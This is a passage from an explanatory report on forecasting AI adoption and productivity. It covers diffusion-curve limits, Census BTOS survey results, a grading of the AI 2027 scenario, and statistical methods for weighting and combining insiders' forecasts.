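
Both pairs reasonably summarize past products, yet one gives nearly seven times as much adoption as the other after ten years. A forecaster can narrow the choice by using values from similar products only. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, related the values from 213 applications to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method. But the collection leans toward fast adoption. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model* that most past data describe innovations that succeeded, so a forecast based on them assumes the new one will succeed too.

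### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic curve, a simpler S-curve, shows the problem most clearly. Its yearly growth is *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the adoption rate, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1, so the ceiling hardly affects growth and a slightly higher *k* can make up for a much lower ceiling.

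Suppose 5% of firms use a technology in year 0 and 10% use it in year 2. Both points fit a curve with a ceiling of 40% and a growth rate *k* of 0.42, but they also fit one with a ceiling of 90% and a *k* of 0.38.

| Ceiling | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 29% | 38% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 41% | 76% |

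In year 1 the curves differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, far too little for a survey to detect. The forecasts for year 3 are still almost the same, so a forecaster who only needs to look a year ahead can ignore the ceiling. By year 12 one curve is twice as high as the other.

The Census Bureau's figures leave the same uncertainty. The BTOS adoption rate was 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026. Logistic curves with ceilings of 40% and 90% both fit those two points, but they project about 40% and 73% for November 2031. For early May 2026, halfway between the two surveys, the curves give 21.2% and 20.9%. The actual rate was 19.8%, so both curves were too high by more than three times the difference between them. Adoption rose faster in the second half of the year than in the first. This fits the higher ceiling better, because growth toward a 40%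 ceiling should slow after 20%, but the evidence comes from only three readings.

More frequent surveys would help only if the logistic equation were known to be right. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves with different ceilings that grow at exactly the same rate until adoption reaches half the ceiling. Before that point, a forecaster with unlimited, error-free data could not tell which ceiling applied. Real adoption may behave similarly, because early figures come entirely from innovators and early adopters. If a cautious family firm decides differently from a software company, the software company's record does not show when the family firm will buy.

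Standard fitting methods also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the latest data. In simulations of typical marketing problems, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate *q* by 30%, even though the simulated products followed the Bass model exactly. Across twelve real innovations, each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. A more flexible equation did not fix this, and in a test on six innovations its estimates shifted more.

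### What insiders know about the ceiling

Early sales data cannot determine the ceiling, so Lilien and colleagues advise forecasters to estimate it from another source, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and use the sales data only to estimate *p* and *q*. Insiders can help estimate the ceiling because they know things that a fitted curve cannot show. The owner of a three-person roofing company knows whether it has any paperwork worth automating. A hospital manager knows which uses the law forbids, and a software supplier knows whether it will build AI into the accounting program that thousands of small firms already use.

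The BTOS does not collect the information needed to estimate the ceiling on adoption, because its question about expected use covers only the next six months. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues provided some of it when they gave reasons for not investing in AI. The most common reason, that AI was too immature, could disappear as the systems improve. Another was a lack of skills, which training can fix. Neither reason suggests that those firms will never adopt AI. A survey meant to estimate the ceiling would have to ask firms directly what would make them adopt AI and whether anything could.

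*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the end of 2025. That makes an adoption ceiling below 50% implausible for this group, but it is little evidence about trades such as roofing. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. The share of firms using AI could therefore level off while the amount of use keeps growing, and a curve fitted to that share would miss the growth.

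Estimates of AI's adoption ceiling vary widely depending on which past technology is used for comparison. Goldschlag notes that electricity rose from 9% of American manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53% in 1929. The first industrial robot went into service in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of manufacturing establishments used robots, though the share was 31% in transportation equipment manufacturing. Insiders can judge whether AI in their industry looks more like electricity or robots, but they can also mistake today's limits for permanent ones, as the lithography engineers who wrote off optical lenses did.

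The ceiling may also move. Rinehart's testimony to the US Senate, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), describes how farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Manufacturers first built them for narrow uses and only later made them versatile enough for other farms. A curve fitted to wheat farms in 1930 would have shown a ceiling that better tractors later removed. AI systems change much faster than tractors did, so a survey about the ceiling would need repeating.

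### How accurate have these models been?

Diffusion models usually fit past data well, but a good fit is a poor guide to how well they forecast. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* fitted an exponential curve, which never levels off, and two S-curves, the logistic and the Bass, to European sales data. Each explained about 98% of the variation, although the researchers had to fix the ceiling in advance for the two S-curves. The three curves predict very different future sales despite fitting past sales almost equally well.

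A fairer test is to withhold the later data from the model. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) used data up to 2015 to predict the share of the world's electricity that onshore wind and solar panels would generate in 2023.

| Method | Wind, 2023 | Solar, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
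| PROLONG (the researchers' own model) | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The logistic curve predicted less than a third of the actual solar share, and the exponential curve predicted more than double. PROLONG did much better because it uses growth in countries that adopted early to estimate how growth will continue elsewhere. It also allows for a second burst of growth after a slowdown, which a simple S-curve does not. However, the researchers built it after the 2023 results were known, so this was an easier test than a real forecast. A similar model for AI could use the industries that adopted first to forecast the others.

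Other tests point to the same weakness in early data. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model's forecasts of new adopters in later quarters were off by 47% on average, because adoption had not yet begun to follow an S-shape. The study's best model, which represents each household's choice between buying now and waiting, was off by 16%. *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level* found that single S-curves for solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars tended to level off below the level that adoption later reached.

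S-curve forecasts have failed outside technology too. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate failure, so the examples do not show how often S-curves fail. But the paper put the turning point too early and the ceiling too low, which are the errors the fitting studies would lead a forecaster to expect.

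Maier and Scherer show how a careful forecaster can work within these limits. They tried to estimate the ceiling for privately owned electric cars in Germany, but the results were too poor to use, so they fixed the ceiling at 41 million cars. They then started from a wide range of values for *p* and *q* and narrowed it as quarterly registrations came in. With data up to January 2026, different ceilings gave similar forecasts up to 2040, because the model put the peak in new adoptions at around 2056. Expert judgment still mattered at the beginning, when there were few data to correct it. They also had to discard the data from before July 2020, when growth suddenly sped up at about the time the government raised its subsidy for buyers.

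### Trend lines against firms' own expectations

Scored forecasts of AI adoption from diffusion models are hard to find. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that only a few studies offer quantitative diffusion models specific to AI. One of them found that AI adoption at an American higher-education institution was 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks, but one institution is a weak basis for a national forecast.

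*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) fitted several curves to 18 months of data from a large company that had given 1,200 staff an AI tool for analyzing documents. Weekly use dipped and then recovered as the tool changed from a separate chatbot into part of the staff's normal software. The typical errors of the Bass and logistic curves were more than four times those of a two-part model that allowed for the dip. The comparison measures only how well each curve fits past data, and a more flexible curve nearly always fits better.

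The dip suggests that AI use may not follow a basic S-curve, which never falls because it counts everyone who has ever adopted. Surveys such as the BTOS count current users, so their figures can fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reported in November 2026 that surveys disagree on whether generative AI use at work is rising or falling, and that firms in most of the countries surveyed expect to use it less. Some extended Bass models subtract adopters who stop, but forecasters must then estimate another number from the same short series.

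Simple trend lines are easier to test. The table below starts from the BTOS rate in late 2025, just after the Census Bureau broadened its question, and applies trends that a forecaster could have calculated then. The slower straight line rises 4.4 points a year, the rate Poleg found under the old question. The faster one rises 7.6 points a year, which is Poleg's rate scaled up in proportion to the jump in measured use when the wording changed. The constant growth rate of 68% is Allen's figure for the year to September 2025. Forecasts are percentages of firms, and errors are in percentage points.

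| Method | Mid-2026 | Error | 1 November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.5 | −3.4 | 17.3 | −7.7 |
| Straight line, slower | 19.7 | −1.2 | 21.7 | −3.3 |
| Straight line, faster | 21.3 | +0.4 | 24.9 | −0.1 |
| Constant growth of 68% a year | 22.7 | +1.8 | 29.1 | +4.1 |
| Firms' own expectations | 21 | +0.1 | – | – |
| Actual | 20.9 | | 25.0 | |

Every trend was more accurate than the no-change forecast, but the three trends differed by more than seven points after a year. The faster straight line was almost exactly right. A forecaster in late 2025 could have justified any of the three, so part of the faster line's success is luck. Firms' expectations were slightly more accurate than the best trend over the first six months.

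The next round reversed that result. Starting from the 19.8% measured in early May 2026, the faster line gives 23.6% for the beginning of November, 1.4 points too low. Firms surveyed that spring expected at most about 23%, which was two points too low. Two rounds are too few to establish which method is better, but they give no reason to discard either. A trend line can replace a survey of adopters for the next six months with little loss of accuracy, provided the forecaster picks a sensible trend and the survey question stays the same.

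### Multiplying tasks by savings

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity often start from tasks instead of adoption curves. In simplified form, a task-based estimate is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of work AI could do or assist × share of that work for which firms actually use it × cost saving where they use it

The arithmetic from the invoice clerk example can also be applied to a whole economy. Suppose AI could help with 20% of all work, measured by cost, firms use it for a quarter of that work within ten years, and it cuts the cost of the work it's used for by 13%. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.13, or 0.65%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate. According to Baslandze and colleagues, he predicts that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

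| Share of suitable work for which firms use AI | Productivity gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26% |
| 25% | 0.65% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 2.6% |

Doubling adoption doubles the estimated gain, so any error in the adoption forecast produces a proportional error in the result. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar framework and estimated productivity gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Over ten years, the low end adds up to almost the same gain as Acemoglu's limit, while the high end, nearly 18 times as large, would raise productivity by about 13%. When they compared AI with earlier technological revolutions instead, they estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Forecasters can therefore use the framework to organize their assumptions, but they need other evidence to choose among them.

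Researchers can measure the saving per task without asking anyone's opinion. Rinehart cites a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which access to an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by about 34% for novices. But a trial of today's workers can't show how many firms will use such tools in 2034, so a task-based forecaster still has to rely on a diffusion curve or ask the managers who will decide.

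Company data provide a rough check on the size of the gains. A working paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, which Rinehart summarizes, covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and finds that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4%. In the BTOS, firms that used AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. If all of them gained 4%, and output were proportional to employment, average productivity would rise by about 1.3%. If adopters employed 60% of workers, it would rise by 2.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because the study found no significant gain for small firms.

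Even then, 1.3% would not refute Acemoglu's limit, because Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to investment in more capital per worker, which total factor productivity leaves out. The finance chiefs' answers challenge the limit more directly. They imply that AI raised revenue per worker by 0.6% in 2025 alone, and Baslandze and colleagues find that little of this came from extra capital. If the finance chiefs are right, their firms achieved most of Acemoglu's ten-year maximum in one year. However, the figure describes the average firm in their sample, not the whole economy, and it could include higher profit margins as well as greater efficiency. It is also the insiders' own estimate, so it cannot settle a dispute between them and a model.

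### *AI 2027* ran fast on capability and slow on revenue

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, extends trends in computing power, test scores and the length of programming tasks that AI can complete into a story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It gave numbers and dates for these steps, so its authors could check them. In February 2026, their review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

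A development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but by much less than Musk's robotaxi forecasts. The measures behind the average differ widely, as the table shows.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
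| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The overall grade also depends on how the authors averaged the measures. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions, which they consider a worse method, gave 75% or more. The length of coding tasks increased at 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it. The authors used the lower average as their headline, which may ease suspicion that they graded their own work leniently.

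Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to revise their forecast. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening in 2027. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This correction assumes that one speed describes the whole scenario, but revenue grew at a different pace. Slowing every trend in *AI 2027* by a third would have improved its prediction for software repairs but made its revenue prediction worse.

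## How much weight should a forecaster give to insiders?

A weighted average of insiders' forecasts and a trend line can be more accurate than either alone. The forecaster first identifies what kind of insider is speaking and what they are predicting, then corrects the forecast for any known bias and combines it with other sources.

A forecaster should weigh an insider's claims separately, even when they appear in the same sentence, because they can deserve very different weights. For example, the head of an AI company might say that its next model will prepare tax returns as well as an accountant, and that accounting firms will then halve their hiring.

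### Correcting for bias

Suppose managers in an industry forecast that 30% of its firms will use AI a year from now, and their past forecasts were 2 percentage points too low on average. Adding 2 points gives a corrected forecast of 32%, but this assumes the bias is a fixed number of points. If the managers had typically forecast 18% when the outcome was 20%, a proportional correction would multiply the new forecast by 20/18, giving 33.3%. It may not be possible to tell from their past forecasts which correction is right.

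A short record can make the correction do more harm than good, because the average of a few past errors is partly noise. Subtracting it removes the bias but adds that noise, so on average it helps only if

bias > *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of past forecasts and *s* is the typical error that remains once the bias is gone (strictly, the standard deviation of the errors). With a bias of 2 points and a typical error of 3, three past forecasts are enough. With a bias of 0.7 points and the same typical error, it takes 19.

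In the BTOS, firms' six-month expectations were 0.7 points too high on average over four rounds, but those from spring 2026 were one to two points too low. Including them cuts the average bias to between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Subtracting 0.7 points from the spring forecast would have made it less accurate, so for now forecasts of the national rate are best left uncorrected. Industry forecasts need separate treatment because their accuracy varied so much, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis advises forecasters of AI's economic impact to allow for the inconsistency of business expectations.

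Some biases affect the spread of forecasts rather than their average. Executives' forecasts of sales and employment exaggerated the differences between firms by a factor of about two. If the average firm in an industry expects AI to cut its staff by 1% and one firm expects a cut of 7%, a forecaster could halve the difference and expect 4% at that firm. This assumes that forecasts of AI's effects exaggerate differences as forecasts of sales do, which nobody has yet tested.

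It makes more sense to correct the dates in AI company leaders' claims about capability. Under Todd's rule of thumb, a forecaster could read "six months" as about a year, with a range of six to 18 months.

### The weight that minimizes error

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two unbiased forecasts. Let *w* be the weight on the first forecast, *s1* and *s2* the typical errors of the two, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the squared typical error of the combination as

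*w*²·*s1*² + (1 − *w*)²·*s2*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)·*r*·*s1*·*s2*

The value of *w* that makes this as small as possible is

*w* = (*s2*² − *r*·*s1*·*s2*) / (*s1*² + *s2*² − 2*r*·*s1*·*s2*)

Suppose the managers' survey gives 32% after correction, with a typical error of 3 points, and a diffusion model for the same industry gives 38%, with a typical error of 6 points. The correlation between their errors is 0.3.

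1. The product *r*·*s1*·*s2* is 0.3 × 3 × 6, or 5.4.
2. The top of the fraction is 36 − 5.4, or 30.6.
3. The bottom is 9 + 36 − 10.8, or 34.2.
4. The survey's weight is 30.6/34.2, or about 90%, which leaves about 10% for the model.
5. The combined forecast is about 32.6%.

The correlation matters a good deal, as the next table shows for the same two forecasts.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on survey | Combined forecast | Typical error, in points |
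|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 32.6% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 118% | 30.9% | 2.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the model adds nothing to the survey. Claeskens and colleagues show that this happens when the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger, here 3/6. Above that point, the formula gives the model a negative weight, and the combined forecast falls below both of the originals. It does so because the model exaggerates whatever error the two share, so a model forecast above the survey suggests that both are too high. This reasoning is sound if the forecaster knows the correlation exactly. With only a handful of past rounds to estimate it from, it is safer to give the survey 100% of the weight and no more.

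Forecasters often do better by ignoring the correlation. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews large tests in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to account for them, because estimates of correlation are so poor. In the example, ignoring the correlation gives the survey a weight of 80% instead of 89%. If the true correlation is 0.3, that raises the typical error by only 0.05 points.

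Surveys of adopters and trend lines probably share errors. In the BTOS, firms' expectations and the best trend line were both almost right in one round and both too low in the next. Two rounds are too few to estimate the correlation usefully, but if adoption unexpectedly speeds up everywhere, both forecasts will be too low.

### Why a hundred insiders may count as two or three

Shared errors also limit what a forecaster gains by asking more insiders. If all of them are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then *n* insiders are worth

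*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.4, a hundred insiders are worth 100/40.6, or about two and a half. Ten are already worth 2.2, and no number can be worth more than 1/0.4, or 2.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly.

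The true correlation may be higher than 0.4. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) examined half a century of professional forecasts of American GDP. Among pairs of forecasters who had forecast at least 40 of the same periods, every correlation was positive and most were high. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred forecasters are worth only 1.25 independent ones. Comparable figures for AI insiders are hard to find, but managers read the same news, buy from the same few suppliers and face the same price cuts.

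It therefore helps to look for a different kind of source. If each insider has a typical error of 10 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the average of ten insiders has a typical error of 6.8 points. Asking another 90 insiders reduces it to 6.4. Adding to the original ten just one source that is no better than a single insider, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, reduces it to 5.6.

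This arithmetic applies when all the insiders forecast the same thing, such as the national adoption rate. When each manager instead forecasts only their own firm, as in the BTOS, a larger sample cancels out many individual misjudgments, though not the effect of a shared shock.

Averaging forecasts doesn't help when they all err in the same direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that an average beats a randomly chosen expert only when some estimates fall on each side of the truth. In METR's first trial, all three groups expected AI to save programmers time, so averaging their forecasts would have given an error of 53 points, the same as the average of their separate errors.

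### Does it pay to weight experts by their record?

If some insiders are better than others, a forecaster could give the better ones more weight. The best-known way to do this comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has worked on expert judgment since the 1980s. His method starts with test questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

1. Each expert gives a median for every test question, along with a 5th and a 95th percentile.
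2. The analyst scores statistical accuracy, which is high if about 5% of the true values fall below the expert's 5th percentiles, half fall below the medians, and so on.
3. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested performance weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts. It set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy, so most ranges that experts state confidently deserve some suspicion. Cooke writes in the magazine *Resources*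 that reputation is no substitute for testing, because forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status.

Earlier evidence was less convincing. Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers scored it with the same questions and formula they had used to set the weights. The newer test held back some of the questions but kept the formula, which rewards narrow ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke's method had a smaller advantage in the World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease, where performance weights had the higher combined score in 62% of cases, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*.

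Asking experts for ranges provides much of the benefit, whatever the weights. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of 48 experts' medians was 533 because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Averaging the experts' probabilities and taking the median of the result gave an estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the questions, errors from averaging medians were 1.46 times as large as errors from this method with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only another 12% or so.

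Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should never average experts' single-number forecasts, because extreme errors are too common. A survey of AI adoption or job losses should therefore ask each insider for a range. If only single numbers are available, a median is safer than a mean.

The weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and seven of them received all of the weight in some versions and none in others. Critics quoted in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) consider ten test questions too few, and calculate that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546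 judgments.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times, which would change little if the experts differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Experts therefore do differ in skill, even if a dozen questions can't identify the best one.

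The BTOS is a ready source of test questions about AI, because a new reading comes out every two weeks. A researcher could ask 30 hospital managers for ranges on the next few readings for health care, and use their scores to weight their forecasts for 2030. It is not known whether managers who predict the next few readings well will also predict 2030 well. The method also has less support for yes-or-no events, such as a ban on AI in hiring. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes that the evidence for performance weights comes from forecasts of quantities, such as an adoption rate, rather than from probabilities of events.

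A simpler approach, drawn from forecasting tournaments, is to keep the people or programs with the best records and drop the others. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The ten best programs, combined, scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a statistical tie. All 274 programs combined scored 12.08 points below. The large pool included many weak programs, so the result mainly supports removing poor forecasters, not making fine distinctions among good ones.

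The "surprisingly popular" method doesn't require forecasters to have a track record. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to agree. The method selects the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted. The idea is that people with uncommon knowledge tend to know that it is uncommon. Suppose 40% of accountants say that most firms like theirs will use AI to prepare tax returns by 2028, but accountants predicted, on average, that only 25% would say so. The method picks yes, even though most accountants said no.

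In tests on general knowledge, medical images and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Those questions already had answers, which some of the respondents knew or could judge. Similarly, a minority of accountants may know what software their firms have ordered for next year, but nobody has comparable knowledge of employment in 2035, so the method is unlikely to help much with that forecast.

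### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Wang and colleagues note that a simple average of forecasts often beats an average weighted by past errors, even though the weighted average should be more accurate in theory. This has puzzled forecasters for decades. The main explanation is that a forecaster has to estimate the weights, and errors in the weights become errors in the forecast. Claeskens and colleagues show that a combination with estimated weights can be worse than one with equal weights, or even than one of the original forecasts. Smith and Wallis make a similar case in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*.

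Estimating weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past rounds raises the average squared error by about (*m* − 1)/*T*, according to a formula in Elliott and Liao's paper. The record has to be long enough that the gain from using better weights exceeds this increase.

In the survey and model example, equal weights would give an average squared error of 13.95, which is 62% above the minimum of 8.62. The possible gain is large enough that two past rounds would justify unequal weights. If the model's typical error were 4 points instead of 6, the error with equal weights would be only 9% above the minimum, and it would take 11 rounds to justify unequal weights, or more than five years at one round every six months. With five sources and a possible gain of 10%, it would take 40 rounds, or 20 years.

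Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on each source's accuracy staying the same. AI systems, prices and survey questions have changed within the past two years. When Elliott and Liao tested groups of three professional forecasters on new data, the simple average beat estimated weights in about half of the groups, even though all three members of each group had forecast the same 40-plus periods.

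A reasonable compromise is to set each weight halfway between an equal weight and the estimated one. In the example, this gives the survey a weight of 70% and produces a combined forecast of 33.8%. The typical error rises only from 2.9 points to 3.1 if the record is accurate, and the compromise reduces the error that a misleading record would add.

Equal weighting requires screening out bad sources. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used language models as the experts, equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Wang and colleagues describe a screen that suits AI forecasts. It first drops any source that does worse than a naive benchmark, then any whose errors closely duplicate another's.

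### Should a forecaster discount insiders for their stake?

Some people would discount every claim from the AI industry before combining it with other evidence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes the argument that the field's repeated past hype is a reason to expect hype now. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* points to inflated valuations and to "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, though it also finds real breakthroughs. Even without a financial stake, leaders who compete for headlines have an incentive to exaggerate, much like forecasters in contests that reward only the single best forecast. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of such contests, which found that the winning strategy is to exaggerate what one knows and others don't.

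Todd's scoring supports the opposite view, that insiders have earned more trust because outsiders were slower to see recent progress. Todd adds that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd's evidence is mostly about capability and revenue, so it doesn't justify trusting builders' forecasts about employment. Builders also weren't the only group to do well, since many of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* worked outside AI companies. A forecaster who wants an informed view of next year's systems can therefore get much of it from people with less at stake.

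A standard discount can improve one insider forecast and make another much worse. Halving Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code gives 45%, close to the roughly 50% at Anthropic that autumn. Halving Anthropic's forecast of $10.9 billion in quarterly revenue gives about $5.5 billion, but the company took in $11.6 billion. An insider's stake may suggest the direction of the bias, but estimating its size requires a track record. A correction based on that record already includes the effect of the stake, so a further discount would count it twice. Without a record, even the direction of the bias is a guess, so the stake is a good reason to give the insider less weight but not to adjust the number.

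### Suggested weights

The table gives the share of a combined forecast that each kind of insider should get after any bias correction. The rest goes to sources with different errors, such as trend lines, controlled trials, economists and superforecasters. AI forecasting systems are an inexpensive addition. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as what would happen to hiring if AI prices halved.

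The weights are judgments, because most of the records are too short for the formula. Each could reasonably be ten points higher or lower.

| Insider | Target | Horizon | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Capability | Up to 1 year | 50%, with later dates | Sees unreleased systems; leaders were only slightly too optimistic |
| Builder | Own company's sales | Next quarter | 80% | Sees orders arrive; Anthropic's forecast was 6% too low |
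| Builder | Adoption by other firms | 1–2 years | 20% | Doesn't see customers' budgets or obstacles; several forecasts ran a year or more late |
| Builder | Jobs and economic growth | 5 years or more | 10% | Has a large stake and no special knowledge of how employers will respond, the main source of disagreement in the survey by Karger and colleagues |
| Adopter | Adoption rate | 6 months | 50% | BTOS expectations and a sensible trend line have been about equally accurate |
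| Adopter | Adoption rate | 3–5 years | 35% | Knows which firms may never adopt, which early data can't show; has no scored record at this range |
| Adopter | Own firm's hiring | 1 year | 60% | Sets the budget, but tends to exaggerate how much the firm will differ from others |
| Adopter | AI's effect on productivity | 1–3 years | 20% | Gets little feedback; finance chiefs' direct estimates were three times those implied by their other answers |
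| Practitioner | Intensity of use | Up to 1 year | 40% | Observes daily use directly, but recalls hours only roughly |
| Practitioner | Time saved by AI | Present | 10% | Programmers in METR's first trial misjudged it by 39 points even afterward; a trial is much better |
| Practitioner | Jobs in the profession | 3 years or more | 10% | Rarely sees hiring plans and has a strong stake in the answer |
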